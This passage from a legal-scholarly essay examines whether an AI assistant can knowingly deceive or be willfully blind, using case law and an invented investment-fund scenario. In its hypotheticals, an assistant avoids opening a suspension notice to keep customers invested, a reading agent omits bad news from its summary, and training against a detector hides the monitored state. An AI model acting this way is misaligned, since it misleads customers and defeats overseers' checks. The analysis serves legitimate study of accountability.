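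The resemblance is weaker than it looks. Frankfurt's speaker has a purpose, to influence people, and he could have cared about the truth but doesn't. Wachter and colleagues don't attribute such a purpose to models. The experiments are also hard to reconcile with the claim that models are generally indifferent to the truth. The familiarity signal affected whether Claude 3.5 Haiku answered, and the model in Gurnee and colleagues' experiments rarely defended a factual error that the researchers had written into its reply.

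A particular assistant may still be indifferent to the truth on some subjects, and investigators could test for that. They could raise and lower the assistant's internal confidence that the fund is open and record what it tells the customer. If it begins to hedge as its confidence falls, it isn't indifferent, though 60 percent may not have been low enough to trigger a warning. If it gives the same unqualified yes at 95, 60 and 10 percent, its estimate of the truth doesn't affect what it tells customers. That result would be much better evidence of carelessness about truth than a general statement about how developers train language models. It would also resemble version B, where the signal for the suspension had no effect on the reply.

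Wachter and colleagues define "careless speech" as plausible, confident output that contains inaccuracies, misleading references or biased information. They are mainly concerned with subtle errors that accumulate and damage science, education and shared knowledge. Careless speech is not a form of recklessness, because it depends on the output's characteristics and its effects on society. It would therefore cover a false statement that the model produced with complete internal confidence. They found only limited, sector-specific duties to tell the truth in European law, and they propose a new duty on providers to bring their models closer to the truth. As a precedent, they cite a German Federal Court of Justice ruling that held Google liable for defamatory autocomplete suggestions.

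In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) had earlier proposed a standard for individual statements. An AI system should avoid "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that AI systems of its time should have been able to recognize as unacceptably likely to be false. They chose this standard partly to avoid deciding what it means for a system to believe something. They also saw that a rule against only insincere statements would create a loophole, because training may produce a system that sincerely believes a profitable falsehood.

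The same problem affects any test based on internal confidence. It is a new form of the "premium on ignorance" from *St. Amant*, because a developer whose model is always confident leaves no doubts for a claimant to find. Section 526(b) doesn't solve this problem, because a model that is 95 percent confident on poor evidence is as confident as it sounds. The standard that Evans and colleagues propose would cover that model, and in version C a calibrated reading of 60 percent would be good evidence that the assistant could have recognized the risk. But because this is a negligence standard, it could support a customer's claim for carelessness or a regulator's penalty, not a finding of deceit.

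## Willful blindness in a model and in its developer

If liability depends on what a speaker believes or doubts, a speaker can benefit from not finding out the truth. To limit this advantage, courts apply the doctrine of willful blindness and treat someone who strongly suspects a fact but deliberately avoids confirming it as if they knew it. In the fund example, the assistant might avoid reading the suspension notice, or people at the firm might avoid learning what the assistant tells customers.

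### Suspicion and avoidance in the case law

The leading American case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011). SEB, a French manufacturer, held a U.S. patent on a deep fryer whose outside stays cool. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong company, bought an SEB fryer in Hong Kong that had no U.S. patent markings and copied everything except the cosmetic features. Pentalpha then hired an attorney to check whether its fryer infringed any patents, but didn't tell him it was a copy, and he failed to find SEB's patent. An American company resold Pentalpha's fryers, and SEB sued Pentalpha for inducing the infringement. The Court held that inducement requires knowledge that the sales infringe a patent.

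The Supreme Court then held that willful blindness could supply the knowledge if the defendant believed there was a high probability that a fact existed and took deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. The lower court had accepted "deliberate indifference" to a "known risk". The Supreme Court found this too weak, because a risk can be well short of a high probability and an indifferent person makes no effort to stay ignorant. Pentalpha still lost under the stricter test. Its president was a named inventor on many U.S. patents and knew that products made for overseas markets usually lack U.S. markings. The Court could think of no reason for keeping the attorney uninformed except to create "a claim of plausible deniability".

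Under section 2.02(7) of the *Model Penal Code*, a person who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it, unless they actually believe that it does not exist. The person need not have done anything to avoid learning the truth.

English lawyers call willful blindness *blind-eye knowledge*. The main authority is the House of Lords' decision in *Manifest Shipping Company Ltd v Uni-Polaris Shipping Company Ltd (Star Sea)* (2001). A fire broke out in the engine room of the *Star Sea*, and the crew failed to put it out. The insurers argued that the owners had turned a blind eye to the master's incompetence and to defective dampers, and so had knowingly sent an unseaworthy ship to sea. Lord Clyde held that blind-eye knowledge requires "a conscious reason for blinding the eye", with at least a suspicion of the truth. The insurers' argument failed because the trial judge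 had not found that the owners suspected either problem.

A digest of *Manifest Shipping Co Ltd v Uni-Polaris Shipping Co Ltd and Others* quotes Lord Scott's comparison with Admiral Nelson, who put his telescope to his blind eye at the battle of Copenhagen to avoid seeing what he knew he would see. The comparison is odd because Nelson already knew, whereas Lord Scott's test requires only a suspicion that certain facts may exist and a decision not to take any step to confirm them. The Court of Appeal followed the same speech in *Stanford International Bank v. HSBC* (2021) and added that the suspicion must be "firmly grounded and targeted on specific facts".

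The English test seems easier to meet, because a decision to do nothing can satisfy it, while *Global-Tech* requires deliberate actions. The difference may be small in practice, because Pentalpha's most damaging act was its silence toward its attorney, and an appeals court decision that the U.S. Supreme Court cited treats ignorance as deliberate when a person with clear warnings "intentionally failed to investigate".

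### Knowledge or a substitute for it

The majority in *Global-Tech* mentioned two justifications for treating willful blindness as knowledge, without choosing between them. One is that willfully blind people are as blameworthy as people who know. The other is that anyone who knows enough to avoid proof of a fact in effect already knows it.

Justice Kennedy dissented, writing that "Willful blindness is not knowledge" and that judges should not stretch a statute by analogy. A manufacturer might think it highly probable that its product infringes a patent but still conclude that it doesn't, and nobody could then say the manufacturer knew that it did. Kennedy cited a 1994 article by Douglas Husak and Craig Callender to support his point that the doctrine covers people who lack knowledge. Husak and Callender nevertheless think the doctrine only appears to conflict with the principle of legality,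 under which courts may punish only what the law already forbids.

Kennedy also doubted that knowledge and willful blindness are always equally blameworthy. He compared a lawyer who knowingly presents a client's perjury with one who avoids learning that the client is lying, and found it "not obvious" whether they were equally to blame. He thought the doctrine was mostly unnecessary because the law often counts a well-founded judgment of probability as knowledge, and a jury can infer ordinary knowledge from a defendant's efforts to avoid the evidence.

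The legal scholar Alexander Sarch accepts that willful ignorance isn't knowledge, but he defends the law's treating it as knowledge within limits. His *Excerpt from Criminally Ignorant* (2019) calls this treatment a "pretense" and says that not just any blameworthy conduct can replace knowledge. Cheating on one's taxes, for example, can't stand in for the knowledge that an unrelated crime requires. In *Equal Culpability and the Scope of the Willful Ignorance Doctrine* (2014), he argues that the version of the doctrine many courts use covers too many people, and he bases his own version on a duty to investigate reasonably. According to a *Review of Criminally Ignorant*, this duty arises only when someone already suspects the fact, as when a buyer suspects that a pair of trainers is stolen.

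Another review, *Knowledge by Any Other Name*, sets out Sarch's conditions. The person first foresees a risk in something she plans to do, knows she could investigate it without undue harm, and breaches her duty by deciding not to. She later acts while reckless about the same risk.

This dispute matters more for a model than for a person. If willful blindness is a kind of knowledge, a claimant needs to show only that the assistant had a strong enough belief. If it is a substitute for knowledge, justified because the two are equally blameworthy, she must also explain how the assistant could be blamed, and many people who accept that a model can have beliefs would not accept that it can be blamed. A civil claimant could instead justify the substitute by arguing that customers need protection from speakers who profit by not looking. *Global-Tech* gives this argument some support, because the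 majority applied the doctrine to a civil patent claim despite Kennedy's objection that punishing the guilty is not a purpose of patent law.

Willful blindness may add little on the capacity view. If the assistant can open the notice in a second and use its contents, it arguably meets Chopra and White's conditions for knowledge before it opens the file. The doctrine may also be unnecessary in deceit. A speaker who leaves a file closed because he expects it to contradict him hardly has an honest belief in what he says, so *Derry v Peek* already covers him. Willful blindness is most useful where a statute requires knowledge.

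### What could count as a suspicion

Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, quotes a trial judge who told jurors that they could not "take the top of a man's head off" to see what he intended. Investigators can look inside an algorithm, and Ashton expects that anyone with access could perfectly observe how likely it judges an outcome to be. That is too optimistic for language models, because probes err too often. Ashton also notes that some algorithms never explicitly predict the results of their actions. Similarly, an assistant might answer from a list of file titles without estimating whether the fund is suspended, and it would then have no suspicion to investigate.

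To meet the first requirement, a claimant would need a calibrated reading of the assistant's confidence that this fund has suspended withdrawals, taken after it saw the warning and before it replied. A reading that merely registers the word "suspension" would not be enough. Investigators can check for this by moving the file to another fund's folder. The assistant would still see the word but would have less reason to suspect anything about the fund the customer asked about, so a reading of its confidence should fall. This check also bears on the English rule that a suspicion must be targeted, since a large firm's files may contain dozens of suspension notices, most of them about other funds or out of date.

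Courts have not said what percentage counts as a high probability. In version C, the assistant was 60 percent confident that the fund was open, which leaves a 40 percent chance that it was not. That may be enough for recklessness, but it is not a belief that a suspension is highly probable, so the assistant would not be willfully blind even if it had decided against running a search.

The outcome can also depend on when the internal signal is measured. Suppose the assistant's confidence in a suspension is high when it sees the title, but it then reads a brochure that persuades it the fund is open. Under the *Model Penal Code*, that belief is a defense. Sarch's conditions are also not met, because the assistant no longer disregards a risk when it answers. Measuring the signal when the assistant sees the title and again just before it replies would show whether the suspicion lasted.

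### What could count as avoidance

An assistant that searches files and works with other programs can stay ignorant in several ways, and each can also have an ordinary explanation.

| What the assistant does | Ordinary explanation | What would suggest avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves a relevant file unopened | It leaves most files unopened | It opens similar files when their titles suggest good news |
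| Doesn't run an available search | It rarely searches for simple questions | It searches for similar questions unless something hints at a restriction |
| Tells another AI agent not to report something | It wants shorter reports | The instruction leaves out only bad news |
| Ends its reasoning early | It has a length limit or a habit of brevity | It stops sooner when the next step would reveal a restriction |

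The instruction to another agent would be the strongest evidence, because sending it takes effort. It also resembles Pentalpha's control over what its attorney could discover. An unopened file is much weaker evidence, because leaving it unopened saves effort.

Mondaq's *Hong Kong court considers tests for dishonesty and blind eye knowledge* quotes a judgment that calls someone who fails to ask out of stupidity an "honest blunderer". A person with blind-eye knowledge does not ask because he suspects something is wrong and an answer would turn his suspicion into knowledge. An assistant that skips a file to finish sooner is an honest blunderer. To prove blind-eye knowledge, the claimant has to show that the assistant skipped the file because of what the file would reveal.

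Training can reward a model for avoiding information, even though nobody can sue the model and ignorance gives it no legal protection. Suppose the firm's developer gives the assistant 1 point whenever a customer stays invested, and deducts 5 points whenever the assistant contradicts a document it has opened. Suppose also that customers who learn of a suspension always leave. If the assistant opens the suspension notice and tells the truth, it scores 0. If it opens the notice and says the fund is open, it scores 1 − 5 = −4. If it leaves the notice closed and says the same, it scores 1. Training would then favor leaving such notices closed, even if the developer added the penalty to discourage lying.

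### The fund example, version D

In version D, the assistant sees five titles in the fund's folder, including "withdrawal suspension notice". It opens the brochure but not the notice, and tells the customer that the fund allows withdrawals at any time. A calibrated probe puts the assistant's confidence that withdrawals are suspended at 85 percent after it reads the titles and 80 percent just before it replies.

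Under the *Model Penal Code*, those readings could be enough by themselves if a court accepts them as awareness. Under *Global-Tech* and *The Star Sea*, the claimant also has to prove why the assistant didn't open the notice. Investigators can't determine this from the log of one conversation, so they replay the conversation 200 times under each of several conditions and count how often the assistant opens the notice before replying. The table gives invented results for two assistants that behave alike in the original conversation.

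| Condition | Careless assistant opens it | Avoiding assistant opens it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 24 of 200 | 24 of 200 |
| File retitled "withdrawal reopening notice" | 26 of 200 | 150 of 200 |
| Internal suspicion reduced, title unchanged | 22 of 200 | 128 of 200 |
| Limit on time and number of steps removed | 158 of 200 | 31 of 200 |
| Instruction to keep customers invested removed | 25 of 200 | 141 of 200 |

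The careless assistant opens the notice only when it has plenty of time, and neither the title nor its own suspicion makes much difference. Whether the avoiding assistant opens the notice depends on what it seems likely to reveal, and extra time has little effect. With about 200 runs on each side of a comparison, differences of less than six or seven percentage points could easily be due to chance.

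Reducing the suspicion is the most informative change, because it connects the two legal requirements. A careful assistant should check more when it is more suspicious, so reducing its suspicion would make it open the notice less often, while a careless assistant would change little. If an assistant instead opens the notice more often, it was avoiding the notice because of its suspicion. Investigators should also make random changes of the same size, as in version B.

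These figures also give a rough estimate of how likely it is that suspicion caused the assistant to leave the notice closed in the disputed conversation. The avoiding assistant left the notice closed in 176 of 200 runs with its suspicion intact, but in only 72 with its suspicion reduced. The suspicion therefore accounts for at least 104 of the 176 cases, or 59 percent. That meets the usual civil standard of more likely than not, but falls far short of proof beyond reasonable doubt.

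The firm could still argue that the pattern is a reflex, like the opossum's, and that the assistant never decided anything. The last row of the table is some evidence against this, because the avoidance mostly disappears when the assistant no longer has a reason to keep customers invested. Investigators could also put the text of the notice into the conversation. If the assistant then tells the customer about the suspension, its ignorance made the false answer possible. If it still says the fund is open, it didn't need to avoid the notice to mislead her, and the case looks more like version A or B.

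Another defense is that the assistant had a good reason not to open the file. The firm may have told it not to open documents meant for compliance staff, in which case it would have left the notice closed to protect confidential information, not to remain ignorant about the fund. That defense would be weaker if the assistant opened other compliance files whenever their titles looked harmless. Even if the defense succeeded, the claimant might still prove recklessness, because the assistant had no good reason to give an unqualified answer when it was 80 percent confident of a suspension.

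Experiments of this kind might answer part of a wider criticism of the doctrine. Simons (2022) considers the doctrine justifiable in principle but highly problematic in practice, and argues that courts should narrow it sharply or suspend it until research shows that it can work accurately, consistently and fairly. Researchers can run a model through the same events 200 times with its suspicion reduced, which is impossible with a human defendant. These replays would give jurors better evidence of why the model didn't open the file, though jurors would still have to decide what counts as a high probability and whether a model's tendency amounts to a decision.

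### A firm that does not check

The same two requirements apply to the people who run the assistant. Ashton suggests that willful blindness could stop an owner from denying that it knew its algorithm's intent, although that intent would only be evidence of the owner's state of mind. The Court of Appeal's decision in *Stanford* shows how hard such a case can be to make.

A company has blind-eye knowledge only if someone in it had a targeted suspicion and decided not to ask questions that might confirm it. Stanford International Bank collapsed in 2009 with debts of more than $5 billion, after its owner had used it to run a Ponzi scheme. Its liquidators sued HSBC, where it had accounts, for dishonestly assisting the fraud. They had many of HSBC's documents and statements from the staff most closely involved, but they could not name anyone at HSBC who had suspected the scheme and chosen not to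 ask. They argued that management had let HSBC be run so badly that "nobody ever got to the point of realising" what Stanford was. Sir Geoffrey Vos answered, "That is negligence not dishonesty."

An investment firm is therefore not willfully blind if it has never considered running a truth probe, or if it rejects one as too expensive without suspecting any particular answer. Everyone at the firm may know that the assistant sometimes gets things wrong, but if only 1 answer in 100 is a knowing falsehood, they have no reason to think that the answer about withdrawals is probably one. The firm would be willfully blind if a manager read a customer's complaint that the fund had refused her withdrawal, was told that a two-second check would settle the matter, and said not to run it until the quarter had ended.

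Perrier proposes treating a firm as willfully blind in cases like this if it deliberately declines to run a check that takes very few resources, is very reliable, or both, so that the check's score on the measure of corporate knowledge is close to 1. Other signs are disabling a search index that would find incriminating documents, filtering out alerts from a well-calibrated model, keeping relevant files outside company-wide searches, and refusing to do simple validation that would expose a system's flaws.

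In one of Perrier's examples, a regulator warns a financial firm that certain transaction patterns suggest attempts to evade sanctions. A query for those patterns would take seconds and be almost perfectly accurate, but a senior manager tells the compliance team not to run new checks until the next scheduled audit. The example fits the case law well because the regulator's warning provides the suspicion and the manager's instruction is the deliberate act.

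Another example is less clear. A data scientist notices signs of a serious side effect during a drug trial, and her manager tells her to keep to the approved analysis plan. In Perrier's version, the manager fears the result could prevent the drug's approval. Without evidence of that motive, the instruction could be sound practice, because researchers who keep testing for unplanned patterns will eventually find some by chance. The Court in *Global-Tech* relied on the lack of any innocent reason for Pentalpha's silence, and a claimant here would have to rule out the possibility that the manager only wanted to avoid chance findings.

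Perrier's definition of willful blindness starts with a firm that is aware of a high probability that a fact is true, but the score measures only how easily the firm could have found the answer. In Perrier's toy simulation, a company with an old keyword search misses the incriminating documents and scores 0, while a company with a modern search scores 0.83. Perrier says a regulator could treat the first company's reliance on its poor search as deliberate avoidance. But that company didn't have the better search, and the simulation doesn't model suspicion. Its failure to find the documents is negligence at most, unless someone chose the keyword search because it would miss them.

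### When the check is unreliable

The firm's best defense may be that its probe was too unreliable for a flag to make a knowing falsehood highly probable. In the earlier calculation, the probe caught 90 of 100 knowing falsehoods and also flagged 495 of the other 9,900 answers, so only about 15 percent of the flags were correct. An officer who ignores one of those flags ignores a risk that falls short of a high probability. A flagged answer would more likely than not be a knowing falsehood only if the probe flagged fewer than 90 of the other answers, a false-positive rate below about 0.9 percent. For the probability to reach 80 percent, the probe could flag only about 22 of them, or 0.2 percent.

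Perrier also requires reliability, but the formula measures it by the check's total error rate, which misses this problem. The probe above makes 10 mistakes on the knowing falsehoods and 495 on the other answers, so it is wrong about 5 percent of the time. If it takes two seconds and the reference time is ten, it scores (1/1.2) × 0.95, or about 0.79. That is above the threshold of 0.7 that Perrier uses in the simulation, even though 85 percent of the probe's flags are wrong. A check that never flagged anything would be wrong only 1 percent of the time and would score higher.

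In the same simulation, the modern company's score falls below 0.7 once its checking step is wrong more than about 15 percent of the time. The share of flags that are correct would be a more sensible measure for willful blindness, because it determines what someone who sees a flag has reason to believe.

The defense is weaker when the flags point to something specific. Suppose a manager sees a summary showing that 37 of the week's 40 flags concern withdrawals from one fund, and she orders the log deleted before anyone reads it. The cluster gives her reason to suspect a single fact, which anyone could check in the fund's file, though it doesn't prove that the answers were false, because the probe may be misreading one common phrase. If she believed the answers were probably false, deleting the log could be the deliberate act that *Global-Tech* requires. If an automatic policy deletes every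 log after 30 days, the deletion is much weaker evidence that anyone was trying to avoid the truth.

A firm can also keep its probe unreliable on purpose. If a manager suspects that the assistant is misleading customers about this fund, and leaves the probe uncalibrated so that nobody can take its flags seriously, the probe's poor quality is evidence against the firm. The suspicion has to come from a source other than the probe, such as complaints or a few answers checked by hand. Training a model against a detector can also hide the state that the detector measures, so an absence of flags after such training would be weak evidence that the answers had become honest.

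Sarch would extend the law to some of the firms that these rules leave out. In *Beyond Willful Ignorance*, he argues that if equal blame justifies treating willful ignorance as knowledge, it also justifies treating some reckless ignorance that way. He is concerned about lawyers, accountants and other professionals who have an incentive to remain ignorant of their clients' fraud. A developer that profits from its assistant's answers and never checks them has a similar incentive. The argument is consistent, but it is hard to reconcile with *Global-Tech*, which distinguishes willful blindness from recklessness, or with *Stanford*, which rejects even gross negligence as a basis for dishonesty.

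A firm could also set things up so that nobody meets both requirements. Suppose a manager who has heard nothing about this fund blocks the assistant from opening any compliance file, because customers who hear about restrictions tend to leave. The assistant can still see the title "withdrawal suspension notice", so it has the targeted suspicion, but it was the manager who took the deliberate step that kept it from finding out.

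## Whose knowledge it would be: components, agents and companies

Willful blindness requires both a suspicion and a deliberate effort to avoid confirming it. If the assistant's internal state indicates a possible suspension and a manager blocks access to the compliance files, the assistant supplies the first element and the manager the second. A claimant would have to combine the two, and would first have to establish that the assistant's internal state counts. Even if a court accepted that state as knowledge, a model cannot be a defendant, so the claimant would need a rule that attributes the knowledge to a person or company she could sue.

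### How an agent's knowledge reaches a principal

The law usually imputes an agent's knowledge to the principal, the person or company for whom the agent acts. Section 5.03 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), the American Law Institute's summary of agency law, imputes to the principal notice of any fact that the agent knows or has reason to know, if the fact is material to the agent's duties. It does not do so if the agent is acting against the principal's interests or owes someone else a duty to keep the fact secret. Trans-Lex's *Attribution of knowledge to principal* (2020), an entry in a collection of principles of international business law, explains that a principal should not be able to misuse the agency arrangement by pleading ignorance of what the agent knew.

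A clerk who handles suspension notices would easily meet these conditions, but software fails the initial requirement that an agent be a person. A comment in the same Restatement describes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, describes this as the apparent consensus but points out that the comment includes the qualifier "at present" and cites only one article in support. Earlier scholars had disagreed, including John Fischer, who argued in 1997 that if a business uses a computer as it would use a human agent, the law should treat the two alike.

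Even then, agency law might not help the claimant much. Kolt quotes Simon Chesterman's objection that a principal is not liable for what an agent does beyond its actual or apparent authority. A firm could use that rule to deny liability for an AI system's unexpected actions, when customers most need someone to sue.

If the assistant is only an instrument, what it computed from the notice does not count as the firm's knowledge, just as the contents of a filing cabinet would not. In *Sullivan*, the U.S. Supreme Court refused to treat a newspaper as knowing what was in its own files.

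Mukherjee and Chang mention how Roman law dealt with slaves, who were not legal persons. Creditors could sue a master over business that a slave had conducted with a fund the master had entrusted to the slave. A legal system can therefore hold one person liable for the dealings of an agent it doesn't recognize as a legal person. But those creditors were enforcing debts, and a debt doesn't depend on whether anyone knew a statement was false.

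If a court attributed the software's conduct to the people who deploy it, as Gervais and Nay propose, the software's reply would count as the firm's statement. A claimant alleging fraud would still have to identify a mind that knew the statement was false.

### The programmer's knowledge

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd*, the Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) looked for that mind in the person who wrote the software. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. B2C2 traded on it with a program that its director, Mr. Boonen, had designed and set to offer ether at 10 bitcoin each if the exchange's list of orders was empty or nearly empty. In April 2017, a fault at Quoine emptied the list and caused its system to buy ether for two customers at about that price, roughly 250 times the going rate. Quoine canceled the trades and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued in its defense that B2C2 had known the customers were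 making a mistake.

Nobody on either side knew about the trades while they were happening. The majority held that the court should examine the programmer's knowledge from the time he wrote the program until the program made the contract. They included the period after he wrote it to cover someone who learns of a mistake and leaves the program running to profit from it. Boonen emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown" the next morning, after the contracts had been made.

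Two commentators had objected that a programmer cannot know about a mistake nobody has made yet. The majority answered that the programmer need only know about the type of mistake. The majority asked whether Boonen knew, or ought to have known, that only someone acting under a mistake would ever accept his price, and whether he meant to take advantage of such a mistake. The defense failed because he had chosen the price mainly to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened.

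The majority's reasoning covers deterministic programs, which do what the programmer set them to do. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law*, an article about contracts made by other kinds of AI, says that a deterministic algorithm gives the same output for the same input and applies pre-programmed rules to reach pre-set conclusions. An operator can make a language model answer a question the same way each time by switching off the random element in its choice of words, but nobody has set that answer in advance. Boonen's state of mind was informative because he had picked the number 10, but nobody picked the words "at any time".

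If knowing the type of mistake is enough, that could still help with the liability gap in the Law Commission's example, which depended on how specific a company's awareness must be. Suppose a developer rewards an assistant for keeping customers invested, and knows that such rewards tend to produce false assurances about access to money. Under the reasoning in *Quoine*, the developer would not have to foresee the specific false answer or the specific fund. But the rest of the test is hard to satisfy. "The fund allows withdrawals at any time" is true of many funds, so a developer who trained the assistant to say it where appropriate would probably escape a finding of knowledge, as Boonen did. The firm's own staff are more exposed, because the compliance officer who ignored the probe's alert is in much the same position as a trader who discovers a mistake and lets his program keep running.

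The trial judge had expected the law to develop further for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own". Judge Mance, who dissented on appeal, proposed asking what any reasonable trader would have thought if he had known what was going on. Since the answer was obviously that something had gone badly wrong, Mance would have let Quoine undo the trades. An employee who saw both the suspension notice and the assistant's reply would also notice the problem at once, but deceit requires someone who actually knew. Mance's test suits the remedy he had in mind, setting a contract aside, which a misled customer can often obtain even if the misstatement was innocent.

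### Adding innocent minds together

The claimant might instead combine what different people knew. The buyers of a bungalow tried this in *Armstrong v. Strain* (1952), a Court of Appeal case. Strain, the owner, had needed to have the bungalow underpinned five times because the clay beneath it shrank. According to isurv's *Armstrong v Strain*, he didn't tell his estate agents. One of them, believing it was true, told a buyer that any building society would lend £1,200 on the house. The buyers argued that principal and agent are one in law, so Strain's knowledge and the agent's statement together amounted to fraud. The Court of Appeal held that dishonesty can't be established by combining an innocent principal with an innocent agent.

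Strain counted as innocent because he did not know what the agent was saying. The result would be different if an owner authorized the false statement, or kept the agent ignorant in order to mislead a buyer. Judges recognized these exceptions as early as *Cornfoot v Fowke* (1840).

The digest *Armstrong v Strain* quotes the trial judge, Devlin, who distinguished two senses of knowing a fact. In the first, a man knows whatever he has been told and has "pigeon-holed" in his brain, more or less accessible if he needs it. In the second, he knows a fact only when he is fully conscious of it. Deceit requires knowledge in the second sense. This counts against the capacity view, because a man could readily retrieve and use a pigeon-holed fact. Like the *Model Penal Code*, Devlin's wording could be read to require conscious experience, although he was distinguishing only between two conditions of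 a human mind.

American courts have sometimes treated the combined knowledge of a company's employees as the company's own. *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987) concerned a law requiring banks to report cash withdrawals of more than $10,000. A customer repeatedly withdrew more than that by handing a teller several checks at once, each for less than $10,000, and the bank filed no reports. The trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of its employees' knowledge, so if one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement and a colleague knew another part, the bank knew both. The federal appeals court in Boston approved this instruction, reasoning that companies routinely divide information among their staff.

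Logicians call what the judge described *distributed knowledge*. A group has distributed knowledge of something if it follows from everything the members know between them, whether or not any member has worked it out. Suppose a compliance clerk knows only that the fund is suspended, and a telephone clerk knows only that he told a customer it was open. Someone who knew neither fact would face four possibilities, since the fund could be open or suspended and the telephone clerk could have said either. The compliance clerk can rule out the two in which the fund is open, and the telephone clerk can rule out the two in which he said "suspended". That leaves only the possibility in which the fund is suspended and the clerk said it was open. The firm therefore has distributed knowledge that the customer received a false answer, although neither clerk knows this.

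Gervais and Nay call the pooling of employees' knowledge an explicit legal fiction, which courts justify by the need to hold powerful organizations accountable. Pooling is easier to defend for a reporting duty than for fraud. A bank has to organize itself to find out which withdrawals it must report, so if each teller knows too little to report one, that is part of the bank's wrongdoing. Fraud means asserting something without honestly believing it, and pooling can lead a court to find that a company lied when none of its employees did. Even in *Bank of New England*, where the court pooled employees' knowledge, the crime required willfulness, and the court also relied on evidence that the bank had been flagrantly indifferent to its obligations.

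In *Southland v. INSpire* (2004), a securities fraud case, the federal appeals court in New Orleans refused to pool employees' knowledge to establish a company's scienter. It looked instead to the state of mind of the officials who made or issued the statement, ordered or approved it, or supplied information or language for it.

A later decision, *Makor v. Tellabs* (2008), softened this slightly. The federal appeals court in Chicago gave the example of General Motors announcing that it had sold a million SUVs in a year when it had sold none. An investor could prove scienter without naming the guilty executive, because somebody senior enough to know the truth must have approved so dramatic a claim. The inference is still about what some individual knew, not about the combined knowledge of several employees.

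### The fund example, version E

In version E, the firm divides the assistant's work between two AI agents. A reading agent searches the fund's folder and writes a summary of at most 60 words. A writing agent uses that summary and the customer's question to write the reply. The reading agent opens the suspension notice, but its summary covers only the fund's fees, strategy and normal withdrawal terms. The writing agent then tells the customer that the fund allows withdrawals at any time. A well-tested probe scores that claim at 0.05 in the reading agent and 0.93 in the writing agent, so the first treats it as false and the second as true.

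If two honest clerks had done this, nobody would be guilty of deceit under *Armstrong*. *Southland* helps the claimant more, because it also counts the state of mind of people who supply information for a statement. The reading agent did that, so its state would count if a court treated it like an employee. It would still matter why the summary left out the suspension.

The reading agent may have run out of words, as a careless clerk might. But suppose it wrote "no restrictions" while its activations represented the fund as suspended. On the view that a belief state can be knowledge, it knowingly told the writing agent something false, and the writing agent repeated it without knowing it was false. The claimant would not need to combine one agent's knowledge with another's statement, because the reading agent both knew the truth and misstated it. If a manager had told the reading agent to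 omit bad news so that the writing agent would reassure customers, the case would fall under the exception for a principal who purposely keeps an agent ignorant. The claimant would then have a human defendant and would not need the probe.

Replays could help separate these explanations. Suppose the summary omits the suspension in 171 of 200 runs. Investigators then replace the notice with one of equal length announcing lower fees, and the summary omits it only 14 times. The word limit cannot explain this difference. The reading agent is selecting what to pass on by whether it is good news. The replays would not show who wanted that. To find out, investigators would need the firm's instructions and the rewards the developer used in training.

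Mukherjee and Chang fear that chains of AI agents will turn a gap in responsibility into an "accountability chasm". In their example, a user asks an AI system for a report on market trends, and it creates further agents that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user never asked for the copying, and nobody can sue the agents. Mukherjee and Chang would trace the harm back to human choices by drawing a graph of how the people, companies and programs influenced one another. In version E, the graph would run from whoever designed the summary, through both agents, to the customer. It could show that the design was careless or calculated, but it wouldn't change the fact that nobody at the firm knew the reply was false, if that was the case.

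The firm may well run both agents on the same model, and the claimant could argue that there was only one speaker. The strength of that argument depends on where the information was. If the model had learned about the suspension in training, both copies would have it in their weights, though it would stay dormant until something activated it. But when one copy reads a notice during its own conversation, the weights stay the same and nothing enters the other copy's activations.

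### Layers of one model

The firm's lawyer could try the same argument about the layers of a single model. Suppose a probe on layer 15 of a 40-layer model marks the reply as false, while a probe on layer 35, nearer the output, marks it as true. The lawyer might compare the early layers to Strain, who knew about the underpinning, and the late layers to his estate agent, who didn't.

*Overthinking the Truth* (2023), by Danny Halawi, Jean-Stanislas Denain and Jacob Steinhardt, found roughly this kind of division. The researchers gave models tasks preceded by worked examples, some of which had wrong answers, and read off the answer that each layer would have given if the model had stopped there. In the early layers, wrong examples reduced accuracy only a little. After a certain layer, the models that had seen wrong examples became less and less accurate. The researchers traced part of this decline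 to late components that copied false answers from the examples, and disabling those components made the decline smaller. The models were imitating a pattern in the prompt rather than misleading a customer, but an early layer can evidently support a better answer than the model finally gives.

The comparison with *Armstrong* is still a poor one, because of how the layers are connected. In a typical language model, each layer adds its results to what it received:

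h_next = h + f(h)

Here *h* is the list of activations that arrives at the layer, and *f(h)* is what the layer computes from it. Whatever the early layers added is still in the list when it reaches the late layers, unless a layer in between has canceled it. Strain's agent had no such access to what Strain knew. An early layer also has no duties of its own and makes no statements to anyone. Producing a word takes all the layers, and training adjusted them together for that purpose. Courts do not treat the parts of a person's brain as separate parties, so a liar could not defend himself by arguing that the part that controlled his speech lacked knowledge held in another part.

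So it makes sense to treat one model, answering in one conversation, as one speaker. That doesn't automatically win the case for the claimant, because Devlin's distinction applies within a single speaker. If the late layers cancel a signal before the model composes its reply, the parties still have to argue about whether an unused or overridden signal is knowledge.

Whether two parts count as one speaker or two depends on how freely information moves between them, which is a matter of degree. LLaMA-13B passes 5,120 numbers from each layer to the next for every token, while the reading agent passes on 60 words. If the writing agent could ask the reading agent anything, and regularly did, the pair would begin to look like one person consulting his memory. Investigators could ask the writing agent to list the fund's restrictions without letting it search again. The assistant in version B usually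 mentioned the suspension in such a list. The writing agent in version E would have no information about the suspension, which is a good reason to count it as a separate speaker.

### Knowledge in a company's systems

Some scholars would look for knowledge in the company itself instead of adding up what individuals know. Elise Bant, an Australian law professor, argues in her theory of *systems intentionality* that a company reveals its intentions through the systems of conduct, policies and practices it adopts and operates, because a system coordinates many parts toward some result. A court would study how the system works instead of searching for a guilty employee. In version E, the system consists of both agents and the summary that passes between them. If the system regularly drops restrictions and keeps good news, and the firm goes on using it, a court could treat misleading customers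 as something the firm intends.

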